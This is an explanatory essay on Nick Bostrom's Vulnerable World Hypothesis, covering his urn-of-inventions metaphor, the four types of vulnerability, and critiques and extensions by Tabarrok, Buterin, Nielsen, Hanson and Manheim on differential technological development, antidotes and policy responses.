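# White, gray and black balls: Nick Bostrom's urn of inventions

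## What the urn and the colours of its balls mean

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes technological progress as drawing balls from an urn of inventions. Each ball stands for a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings, and a black ball is "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, put out a working paper under the same title in 2018, and the journal *Global Policy* published the final version in November 2019.

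The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces the worry behind Bostrom's urn back to a 1945 speech. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could go on existing or was bound to destroy itself. Bostrom adds definitions precise enough to argue with, which he describes as his main contribution, and does not try to prove that the urn holds a black ball.

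Humanity has drawn a great many balls, most of them white. Bostrom calls their combined effect on the human condition overwhelmingly positive. World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and income per head and life expectancy have also risen over the last two centuries. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. "We have just been lucky", he writes. An urn with no black ball in it would also produce a run of survivable draws. The luck matters because people cannot put a ball back by un-inventing a technology, so their strategy amounts to hoping that every ball still in the urn is survivable.

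The balls represent things people invent, which excludes a meteor but includes more than machines. Bostrom uses "technology" in its broadest sense and counts scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies and even memes as potential black balls. For example, a creed or a new way of running a criminal gang could qualify.

### Hard cases for each colour

Whether an invention counts as a white ball, meaning a beneficial one, can depend on whose benefit is considered. *The dark side of scientific progress* (2023), a retelling in the Italian research foundation FBK's magazine, gives oral rehydration solution as an example. The drink has saved millions of people with diarrheal diseases, and it is hard to think of anyone it has harmed. Modern farming is a less clear case. The evidence that most draws were white consists of human population, incomes and lifespans.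 Bostrom grants in a note that the net effect on other animals is harder to assess, because factory farming mistreats so many of them, and he leaves the question open. In a popular version from 2021, *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe explicitly limit the claim to humans, writing that most balls have been beneficial "to humanity".

Ocean-going ships raise the same difficulty among humans. Bostrom writes that the European inventions behind transoceanic travel and conquest could count as "a black-ball event" for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and some other places. The ships were not a black ball under his definition, which concerns only what happens to the inventors, because the peoples they ruined had not invented them. This is presumably why he calls the result an event. The colour of a ball therefore depends on whose fortunes one considers,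 though this ambiguity matters less for a technology that would bring down the whole world, including its inventors.

Two small societies, the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde, come closest to having destroyed themselves. On Jared Diamond's account, which Bostrom cites, they cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Bostrom discusses them in a note, as "cultures" or local populations, and maintains in the main text that no human civilization seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions. This claim depends heavily on what counts as a civilization.

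Gray balls are inventions that do moderate harm or have a mix of good and bad effects. Bostrom's own example is nuclear fission, which produced electricity and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but it is unclear whether "gray" describes how things turned out or how likely a disaster was. At the peak of the Cold War the world had some 70,000 nuclear warheads. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war, while the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the danger was always very low. If Lundgren is right, fission was much darker than gray, and people call it gray because that war didn't happen.

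The scale also has a gap. A weapon that killed one person in twenty and left civilization standing would be far worse than "moderately harmful", but not harmful enough to be black. Bostrom mentions "various shades of gray", so it would presumably be a very dark gray, but he does not say where the shades end.

People who retell the idea move these boundaries, usually without saying so. The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher’s newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) makes gray balls "neutral" and has them outnumber the white ones. Both changes matter, because a neutral ball harms no one and a history of mostly neutral draws gives much less reason to keep drawing. The newsletter The Working Prototype, in a post titled *the vulnerable world hypothesis*, widens white to include anything "at least manageable". It then describes nuclear weapons as gray, although people manage them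 through regulation, deterrence and luck, so they could be white by the post's own definition. The economically minded critic Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), instead narrows white to a technology that "powerfully increases human welfare". Under that rule a slightly better can opener has no colour, whereas Bostrom would count it as white.

The definition of a black ball covers inventions that destroy their inventors either invariably or by default, two conditions of very different strength. No precaution helps if the destruction is invariable, but inventors facing destruction by default may survive by changing something about their world. In a TED interview, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Chris Anderson said a black ball would "inevitably" bring destruction, and Bostrom corrected him, saying it would do so only by default. Yet Bostrom and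 van der Merwe use "invariably" alone, and FBK Magazine uses "inevitably". The weaker reading must be right, since much of the 2019 paper concerns ways a civilization might survive a black ball.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates the black ball with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The real history starts on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard went for a walk in annoyance and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. Bostrom changes that one fact and supposes that a battery, a metal object and some glass, in the right arrangement, would be enough to make a bomb.

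If Szilard now asks his colleagues to stop publishing without giving a reason, few will listen, but if he gives the reason, he spreads the secret. So, as he did in real life, he wins over Albert Einstein, and the two of them write to President Roosevelt. Suppose Roosevelt manages to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. University departments close. Physicists with no work try to guess what the danger is, some of them guess right, and they tell their friends to show that they know. Someone who opposes the ban publishes the recipe. Spies carry it abroad, where other scientists would have found it anyway.

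The government could go after the ingredients instead. Nobody can do without metal, but the police could seize batteries and the state could ban glass, though it would probably find the political will only after a few cities had been destroyed. Broken glass would remain scattered across the countryside, and people would hide their batteries. Nihilists, extortionists, revanchists and people who just want to see what happens would keep blowing up cities. The survivors would end up living without electricity or glass, subject to informers, police raids and execution on the spot for keeping banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses into nuclear civil wars that stop only when nobody can assemble a bomb from the ruins. If civilization then recovers, people can build the bomb again as soon as they relearn how to make sheet glass and electric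 generators.

The physics is false, but the argument concerns what anyone could have known beforehand. In the interview on Amara, where the recipe is sand in a microwave oven, Bostrom asks how people could have known the answer before they had done the physics. Anderson made the decent objection that if nuclear explosions were that easy to start, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom replied that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but don't happen by chance. This reply works better for the glass and the battery than for hot sand, since lightning has been heating sand for a very long time. But it is enough to support the limited point that nobody in 1933 had grounds to rule out an easy bomb.

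### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

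Bostrom uses that phrase for a world with three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly objects to the act.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, above all when vital security interests are at stake.
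3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers disorder within states, since even well-run ones fail to prevent some murders. That failure is tolerable while a murderer can kill only a few people, but not if the same person can destroy a city. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any threat of punishment, which is over 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. The figure is a guess, but the argument would still hold with a much smaller one if a single person could do enough damage.

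"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. In the TED interview on Amara, Bostrom rounds the death toll to a billion. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of the world's population killed by both World Wars and the Spanish flu combined. By Bostrom's figures, the Great Depression cut world output by at most about 15 per cent, and most of that soon came back. Tabarrok looks further back and finds no event that reaches the threshold, although the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity.

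That would be terrible, but it falls well short of extinction. Bostrom chose the level deliberately, because he wants to know when the danger would be grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and people might accept a great deal to avert a disaster that most of them would survive. He reserves a stricter version, the x-VWH, for catastrophes that end intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects. His terminology is slightly inconsistent, since a black ball "destroys" civilization while the hypothesis requires only devastation, and a world that had lost 15 per cent of its people and rebuilt would not normally count as destroyed. In practice he uses the lower threshold.

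Bostrom regards the truth of the VWH as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because devastation follows only if development continues and the default condition persists. A world that left that condition, through far stronger policing and global governance, might survive drawing a black ball. A vulnerability can also end. In "easy nukes", it begins when someone discovers the recipe and ends if people find an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if they lose the ability to make the bombs.

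### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use for the world to be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same five people could make a pathogen in that year that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to cause devastation, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

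In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, typically states, can cause devastation and have incentives to do it, even if their motives are ordinary. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Many strategists think the Cold War became more stable because, by the mid-1960s, both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Bostrom asks what would have happened if missile submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect. Whoever fired first would have come through relatively unscathed, so each side would have had reason to fire if it feared the other was about to attack. He names several fields that might yield a ball of this kind, including AI.

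In a Type-2b vulnerability, the harm comes from a great many people who each contribute very little. Bostrom's example is a "worse global warming", in which the emissions that in reality point to about 3 degrees of warming would cause 15 or 20. No single driver or farmer makes a difference, and all of them have ordinary reasons to carry on. He also considers an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that an *X* of less than 1 per cent would tempt that half, given how little most people donate to global charity. He allows that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good, which would make the figure higher.

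The last type is accidents, which Bostrom labels Type-0. A technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to devastation that nobody intended. He imagines a high-energy physics experiment that starts a chain reaction, converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroying the planet. Physicists have analysed the possibility and found the chance negligible, but Bostrom worries that such an analysis can contain a mistake. In 1954, American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in it would contribute nothing.

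A Type-0 disaster is one that even well-coordinated people would have caused, because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks. Bostrom describes it as the limiting case of Type-1, in which devastation requires no ill-intentioned person. If rivals rush ahead with a risk they would rather have studied for another ten years, because each fears the other will get there first, he classes the disaster as Type-2a, even if they also miscalculated the risk.

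## Whether white balls can protect against black ones

In the simplest version of the urn, white balls give no protection against black ones. Every ball has a fixed colour, the draws are random, and no draw affects any other. If the urn holds 1,000 balls and one is black, the chance of having drawn it is 10 per cent after 100 draws, 50 per cent after 500 and 100 per cent after 1,000. Bostrom likewise writes that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". The only safe policy would be to stop drawing. He rejects that as unrealistic and argues that a permanent halt to invention would itself be an existential catastrophe.

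But Bostrom's definitions allow a vulnerability to end when people find affordable protection. One ball can therefore cancel the danger of another, which the simple urn metaphor cannot represent. He admits that the metaphor has important limitations and suggests four changes to it.

### Textures, bands, a tube and a crowd

Differential technological development is the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. Bostrom proposed it in 2002 for existential risks and extended it in 2019 to dangers that would devastate civilization without being existential risks. The principle does not require anyone to suppress a technology forever, because the order of development matters even if people eventually develop everything that can be developed. Where protection can't come first, a shorter gap reduces the time the world must rely on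 other countermeasures or on luck.

Nobody could apply this principle if the colour of every ball were a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore gives the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so people have some idea what they are about to pull out. One ball that already feels wrong is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. It could make bomb material easier to produce, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would compensate. He would also leave alone any form of geoengineering that let random individuals drastically alter the climate. He would speed up work on disease monitoring, air filtration and ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

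Next, Bostrom imagines some of the balls tied together with strings or elastic bands, so that pulling one out drags others along. This makes choosing harder, because a band may connect a white ball to a black one. Bostrom advises thinking twice before accelerating the development of DNA synthesis machines, for instance, since they could directly help someone make a weapon. Maxwell Tabarrok, the critic who narrowed the meaning of "white", points out that research into cheaper vaccine manufacturing may also make pathogens easier to produce.

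The urn is also "highly tubular", because some technologies must come before others. No society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. People may be able to delay a distant danger by not drawing the balls in front of it, but an antidote can also be stuck behind a dangerous ball.

Finally, Bostrom replaces the single hand with a throng of prospectors, all reaching in "in hopes of gold and glory, and citations". If one scientist leaves a ball in the urn, another may take it, and this is a common excuse for taking it first. Bostrom answers in a note that a scientist's work would be a waste of time if it didn't make a discovery arrive sooner, so anyone who thinks the work worth doing must believe that it does. Even a month's delay could matter if the technology carries a serious risk every month until defences are ready.

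Differential development depends on the balls' textures, which give clues to their color before they are drawn. How hard it is to carry out depends mostly on the bands that link some balls together, the urn's tubular shape and the crowd of people reaching in. Bostrom calls it "clearly a difficult strategic task".

None of the four changes lets one ball alter another. A commenter on the EA Forum suggests that each draw affects the colours of the balls still inside. Some white balls, such as defensive technologies, "lighten the color" of the gray and black ones. The commenter's example is the past century of medicine, which has lowered the risk of a pandemic caused by humans. In this version, continued drawing need not end in disaster if people are selective enough about which white balls they pursue. The commenter worries that readers who take the simpler urn literally will want to restrict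 science more than they should.

There is a good biological reason to accept this change. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it, not on the laws of physics alone. But a draw could darken the remaining balls as well as lighten them. A pathogen that only a well-equipped laboratory could make becomes much more dangerous once amateurs can make it at home, and Bostrom is suspicious of refinements in biotechnology for this reason. Medicine and amateur bioengineering use much of the same knowledge, so it is not obvious whether the next decade of biology will make the remaining balls lighter or darker.

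### The argument for drawing faster

Tabarrok takes the idea of antidotes much further. In his 2022 essay he argues that people who accept the vulnerable world hypothesis can still favour unconstrained technological progress, even if they care only about avoiding catastrophe.

He assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote, and that there are enough antidotes for each black ball to have its own. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system could all counter bioterrorism. Against "easy nukes" he suggests explosion-resistant buildings, or using the same easy energy to power vehicles that let people live very far apart. Wealth also helps, because rich societies can afford more safety. He puts the ratio of black balls to white at no more than about 1 in 500 million, and concludes that each black ball could almost certainly be matched with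 a different white one.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because even a great many white balls make an antidote likely only if some of them counter the particular danger. Oral rehydration solution, for example, is a white ball, but it would be no use against a bomb made from glass and a battery.

Tabarrok also assumes that all technologies together are safe. If people discovered everything at once, including every possible idea about coordination, they would be "in the safe region". In his view, danger comes only from drawing the balls in a bad order. This premise lets him argue for having more people draw balls at the same time. The antidote has to come before the black ball if people draw one at a time, but if they draw several at once, the two might also come out together.

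Tabarrok argues for speed in cases where the black ball comes first but does not destroy civilization immediately. Suppose a black ball is due in 50 years and its antidote in 100. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in 25 and 50 years, and the dangerous period between them would shrink from 50 years to 25. Acceleration brings distant inventions forward by more years than near ones, so he regards it as a form of differential development in itself.

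Another EA Forum commenter objects that discovering a technology is different from deploying it. Some dangerous technologies could cause a catastrophe if used once, in one place, whereas the protection may have to work everywhere, all the time. Tabarrok suggests that technology for remaking a planet's atmosphere could endanger humanity until people have settled other planets, so it would be good to settle space sooner. The commenter argues that even if people invented both on the same day, someone could misuse the atmospheric technology long before anyone had built a self-sustaining colony. But the commenter acknowledges that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which might help protection spread.

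Tabarrok replies that an antidote has to be cheap and powerful enough to counter the black ball when people draw the two together. A virus that costs $5 per infection, for example, might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. If "antidote" has this meaning, he writes, "then the premise stands".

Under this reply, his claim that drawing a black ball together with its antidote is safe becomes true by definition. But the claim that every black ball has an antidote becomes harder to believe, because finding a vaccine for each virus is no longer enough. The vaccine must also be cheap and reach people before the virus does. At $1 a dose, vaccinating eight billion people would cost only $8 billion, but no vaccine has ever reached everyone on the day of its discovery. Defining an antidote to include fast enough deployment answers the objection but leaves open whether anything meets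 the definition.

The claim that all technologies together would be safe has even less support. The second commenter asks readers whether they would expect the following year to go well if all eight billion people discovered every possible technology tomorrow. Tabarrok concedes that this is "ultimately a matter of opinion" until people understand technology much better. He doubts that any invention is incompatible with civilization in every context, but he cannot prove that none is.

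### How much width and speed would help

Tabarrok doesn't calculate how large these effects would be. A simple illustration, not an estimate of the real odds, suggests that drawing more widely would do very little.

Suppose there is one black ball and one antidote, and civilization survives only if the antidote is drawn first. In a random order, that happens half the time. With ten separate pairs, every antidote comes before its black ball only once in 1,024 cases. So even if every black ball has an antidote, civilization is unlikely to survive random drawing when there are several black balls.

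Now put one pair in an urn of 1,000 balls and count a simultaneous draw as safe, as Tabarrok does. The chance of survival is half, plus half the chance that both balls come out in the same handful:

- Drawing two balls at a time raises survival from 50 to 50.05 per cent.
- Drawing 100 at a time raises it to about 55 per cent.

A larger urn makes the benefit smaller still. In an urn of 500 million balls, roughly the number Tabarrok's ratio implies for one black ball, drawing 100 at a time would improve the odds by about one in ten million. Choosing balls selectively would help far more. If people could read the textures well enough that each antidote had a 90 per cent chance of coming out before its black ball, all ten would do so about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random drawing.

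Faster research protects better than broader research. If a black ball is already out and carries a 2 per cent risk of devastation each year, civilization has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving a 50-year wait for the antidote and about a 60 per cent chance of surviving a 25-year wait. This gain from doubling the speed of research assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, which might be true if the danger comes from a steady number of people trying to use a weapon. If faster research also makes the weapon easier to use and doubles the risk to 4 per cent a year, the chance of surviving the 25-year wait falls back to 36 per cent.

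Drawing balls faster would not help if the black ball were immediately fatal, or if the slow part were building and distributing the antidote rather than discovering it. If there is no antidote, drawing faster only makes the disaster happen sooner.

Tabarrok has another argument for drawing, based on an urn with two balls, one black and one its antidote. If people draw neither, humanity survives for a limited number of centuries until some natural process ends it. If they draw both, humanity is equally likely to go extinct or to survive indefinitely. If each century of survival counts as one unit, the gamble is worth half a unit per century on average, which eventually adds up to more than any finite total. But the same would be true if the chance of survival were one in a million. The argument depends entirely on the endless future, and someone who cares mainly about people now alive has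 little reason to accept the gamble.

Tabarrok and Bostrom disagree more about who should practice differential development than about the idea. Tabarrok calls it "unobjectionable" for researchers and donors to avoid work that looks obviously dangerous. But he doesn't trust a government to sort the balls for everyone, because it would misjudge some and set aside antidotes along with dangers. He expects a ban on laser isotope separation to stop companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want the method for power stations, while North Korea carries on. He also thinks the balls' textures reveal only a technology's immediate effects. If nuclear war killed billions, quantum mechanics would turn out to have been a black ball, but nobody could have known that when physicists were developing it.

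### Dangers without an adequate antidote

Bostrom does not share the premise that there is always an antidote. He writes that differential development is no solution on its own if protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or if destruction keeps the advantage at "technological maturity", when people have come close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that they could ever achieve. He thinks there may be no possible technology that protects against nuclear weapons. If no protection against a weapon is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently unless people lose the ability to make it. Neither Bostrom nor Tabarrok proves his position, but if even one such danger exists, emptying the urn would not make the world safe.

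Whether a white ball can help also depends on the type of vulnerability. Nobody could invent an antidote after a physics experiment had turned the planet into strange matter. The only useful white ball would be a better theory that led the physicists to call off the experiment.

Balls drawn later can also weaken the protection an earlier one gave, so drawing the protective ball first doesn't guarantee lasting safety. Missile submarines, for example, deter a first strike only while they stay hidden, and Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a time when the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. Bostrom also cites a 2017 article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on how better sensors, data processing, AI and drones now threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

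Some of the best antidotes may be institutions rather than machines. Bostrom counts institutional designs as technologies, so a treaty can be a white ball. One example is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons, also very potent greenhouse gases, because they damaged the ozone layer. This broad definition makes it easier to believe that every danger has an antidote. It also means that stronger policing and global governance could count as antidotes, although Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would add to the danger.

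### Defensive technology and who pays for it

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offers a programme for choosing protective technologies without slowing everything else. He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. In *Vitalik's new article*, Buterin (2025) combines all four as decentralized, democratic and differentiated defensive acceleration. The 2023 essay divides the work into large-scale physical defence, biological defence, cyber defence and the defence of information.

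Buterin agrees with Tabarrok that delaying technology forgoes large benefits. A chart of life expectancy over the last century shows dips for both World Wars, but the overall rise is much larger. Unlike Tabarrok, he does not think undirected progress will be enough. Some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and some can reduce the harm that others do, but "maximize profit" will not automatically lead to them. He also asked people on three online platforms whether they would rather give one party a monopoly on a technology too dangerous to release to everyone or delay it by ten years. To his surprise, a large majority on every platform chose the delay, whichever of three possible monopolists was named.

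Buterin's main addition to differential development is the emphasis on decentralization. Bostrom's principle concerns which technologies arrive first, and leaves open who controls them. Buterin returned to the question of control on 28 November 2026 in *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply to the essayist Scott Alexander. Alexander wants to keep open a "Plan C", in which safety-minded AI companies race ahead and then use their lead to make their systems safe. Buterin (2026) objects using one of Alexander's own older ideas, the "asymmetric weapon", which is stronger in the hands of good people than bad ones. Logical debate is an example, unlike violence. He thinks Plan C fails this test because it amounts to the same thing as any other plan in which people who consider themselves the good guys race to get a dangerous technology first.

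Buterin's alternative is to spread protection widely. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argued for wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and international oversight. A useful test for a white ball is whether it favors defense over attack, as a good air filter does by protecting people whoever owns it. Open access is harder to reconcile with the urn, because it gives better tools to the apocalyptic residual as well as to defenders.

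Nielsen also notes that many kinds of safety are roughly public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid, so markets supply too little of them. The problem is worse for protection against a black ball that nobody has drawn yet. In 1933, for example, no one would have paid extra for a house that could withstand a nuclear explosion. Nielsen thinks both Bostrom and Buterin leave this problem unsolved, and he does not want collective safety to depend purely on altruism.

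Nielsen suggests two partial remedies: new financial instruments for funding public goods, some of which Buterin has helped to develop, and a Pigouvian tax, which charges a producer for the harm its product does to other people. He raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax" modelled on a carbon tax. He acknowledges that future harms are harder to handle than immediate ones, and that the same AI models may also bring large benefits to people who never paid for them. A black ball might leave nobody to collect the tax afterwards, so the government would have to charge for the danger in advance. To set the rate, it would need to judge how dangerous a technology is before the damage occurs.

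## Whether a black ball exists, and what would follow

Nobody has drawn a black ball yet. How reassuring that is depends heavily on what one believed before counting the draws. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that starts by treating every proportion of black balls, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. Under this rule, the chance that the next ball is black after *n* safe draws is 1/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 safe draws, for example, the chance is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1 per cent.

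The forecast for the next 1,000 draws is much worse. The chance that the first of them is safe is 1,001/1,002. Each safe draw adds one to the record, so the chance rises to 1,002/1,003 for the second ball and eventually to 2,000/2,001 for the last. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that all 1,000 are safe, which is 1,001/2,001, so the chance of at least one black ball is about half. Similarly, after any long record of *n* safe draws, a civilization has roughly even odds of surviving another *n*.

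But Laplace's rule gives no weight to the possibility that the urn contains no black balls. Suppose someone is initially 50 per cent confident of that and spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over all possible rates of black balls. An urn with no black balls always gives 1,000 safe draws, while an urn with a rate picked at random from that range does so on average once in 1,001 times. After 1,000 safe draws, this person is 99.9 per cent sure that there are no black balls, and the chance of drawing one in the next 1,000 is about 1 in 2,000, compared with about a half under Laplace's rule.

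This is too optimistic, because a run of safe draws mostly rules out urns full of black balls, which hardly anyone believed in. An urn with one black ball in a million would produce 1,000 safe draws 99.9 per cent of the time, so the run barely distinguishes it from an urn with none. All these calculations also assume that the draws are alike, but they are not, and the safety of flint axes and clay pots is poor evidence about engineered viruses.

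Survivorship weakens the evidence further, because any civilization that can look back over its inventions must have survived them. If 1,000 civilizations drew from urns so dangerous that only ten survived, each of the ten would have the same record of survival as a civilization that had never been in danger. Survival can still be some evidence of safety. A man who has eaten twenty kinds of mushroom from a wood has some reason to think the wood is safe, even though he would not be alive to consider the question if one had killed him.

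The problem is much smaller at Bostrom's threshold for devastation, since a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent to record it. Near misses also leave witnesses. Bostrom notes that President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, and that during the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. He also looks at other species, whose extinctions humans can study from outside. Some biologists think that certain adaptations, such as self-fertilization in flowering plants, help a lineage at first but later lead to its extinction. These may be black balls if adaptations count as inventions.

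### What might be left in the urn

Chris Anderson objected that easy nukes would already have gone off by accident, and people make the same argument about ice-nine, a fictional form of water that turns ordinary water solid on contact. Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried almost none of them, but a person who understands water could aim for the dangerous ones. He doesn't think ice-nine is likely, but he points out that people generally find new weapons by using better understanding to guide their search, so a long run without accidents is weak evidence against them.

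He also imagines a planet whose inhabitants have never seen a fire and could not suspect their danger. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin, inert coating. But a little oxygen and an intense spark would ignite the sand, and burning magnesium is hot enough to pull more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide, so the fire would sustain itself and spread. Anyone who knew the chemistry could start the fire, though the idea would seem absurd to everyone else. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, and lightning or a meteor might have lit such a planet long before anyone lived on it. The example shows that a world with a safe history can still be extremely dangerous, but not how common such dangers are.

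Nielsen names a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are now. He calls it a "very rough" converse of the vulnerable world hypothesis and sees a continuum between the two. Both could be true. If the worst ball in the urn would kill a fifth of humanity, the world would meet Bostrom's threshold for vulnerability while still being friendly in Nielsen's sense. Nielsen assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly but now has doubts. He thinks many technology enthusiasts treat this as obvious without ever having argued for it.

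The economist Robin Hanson (2018) is more sceptical. In a blog post soon after the working paper appeared, he acknowledged that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable, but questioned the wider belief that guns, germs, hacking and the like let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He later added a remark by Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

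This is good evidence against the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about black balls, because a black ball would be a sudden break in the series. For example, a chart of weapons drawn up in 1933 would not have helped anyone predict easy nukes.

Civilization might also collapse without drawing a black ball. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that white and gray balls can pile up until the systems built from them become too fragile to survive a shock. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails with probability *F*<sub>i</sub>, the whole system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *F*<sub>N</sub>). With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, that probability is 63 per cent. A family farm once depended on draft animals and a blacksmith, and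 could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellites, chip factories and remote servers, which can fail for every farm at once. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed a pigment factory, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint relied on it.

Manheim expects companies to underinvest in resilience, because a company can lose no more than its own existence, even if its failure may bring down others. Moderate investment could make things worse, because rarer failures give people time to build larger and more tightly connected systems before one fails. He says his hypothesis assumes that at least one critical system keeps trading resilience for efficiency, that people cannot return to simpler methods, and that failures spread or strike together. He thinks the risk is probably not critical yet. Engineers have made computer networks robust by design,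 so growing complexity need not bring fragility. But if he is right, proof that the urn holds no black ball would not show that the world is safe.

### Four ways to make a vulnerable world safer

Bostrom lists four possible responses to a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that fewer would use a dangerous technology destructively.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
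4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom finds the first two weak. Since he rules out a general halt to invention, restricting technology can only mean avoiding selected dangers, which gives partial protection. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply accepted by *Global Policy*, thinks Bostrom gives up on restriction too early. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who can find a fault among thousands of parts because he knows how they fit together. But a good map would also help the apocalyptic residual find the black balls. Bostrom warns in a note that risk assessment can itself increase risk in this way.

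Changing motives does little against a Type-1 vulnerability, where a handful of people can cause devastation. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who can't be deterred from causing devastation, would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is small because nobody knows how many people it would take to devastate civilization with the technology, and he treats each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) as about equally likely. If 8,000 people are undeterrable, they could cause devastation with any technology that requires up to 8,000 users, which covers 3.9 tenfold ranges. Halving their number to 4,000 leaves 3.6, so the risk falls by about 8 per cent.

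Motives matter more when only a few states can do the damage. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two nuclear powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. When the danger comes from billions of people acting for small gains, greater altruism helps only in a narrow range of cases. If people became willing to give up 2 per cent of their income instead of 1 per cent, that would prevent only the disasters in which the private gain lies between those two figures.

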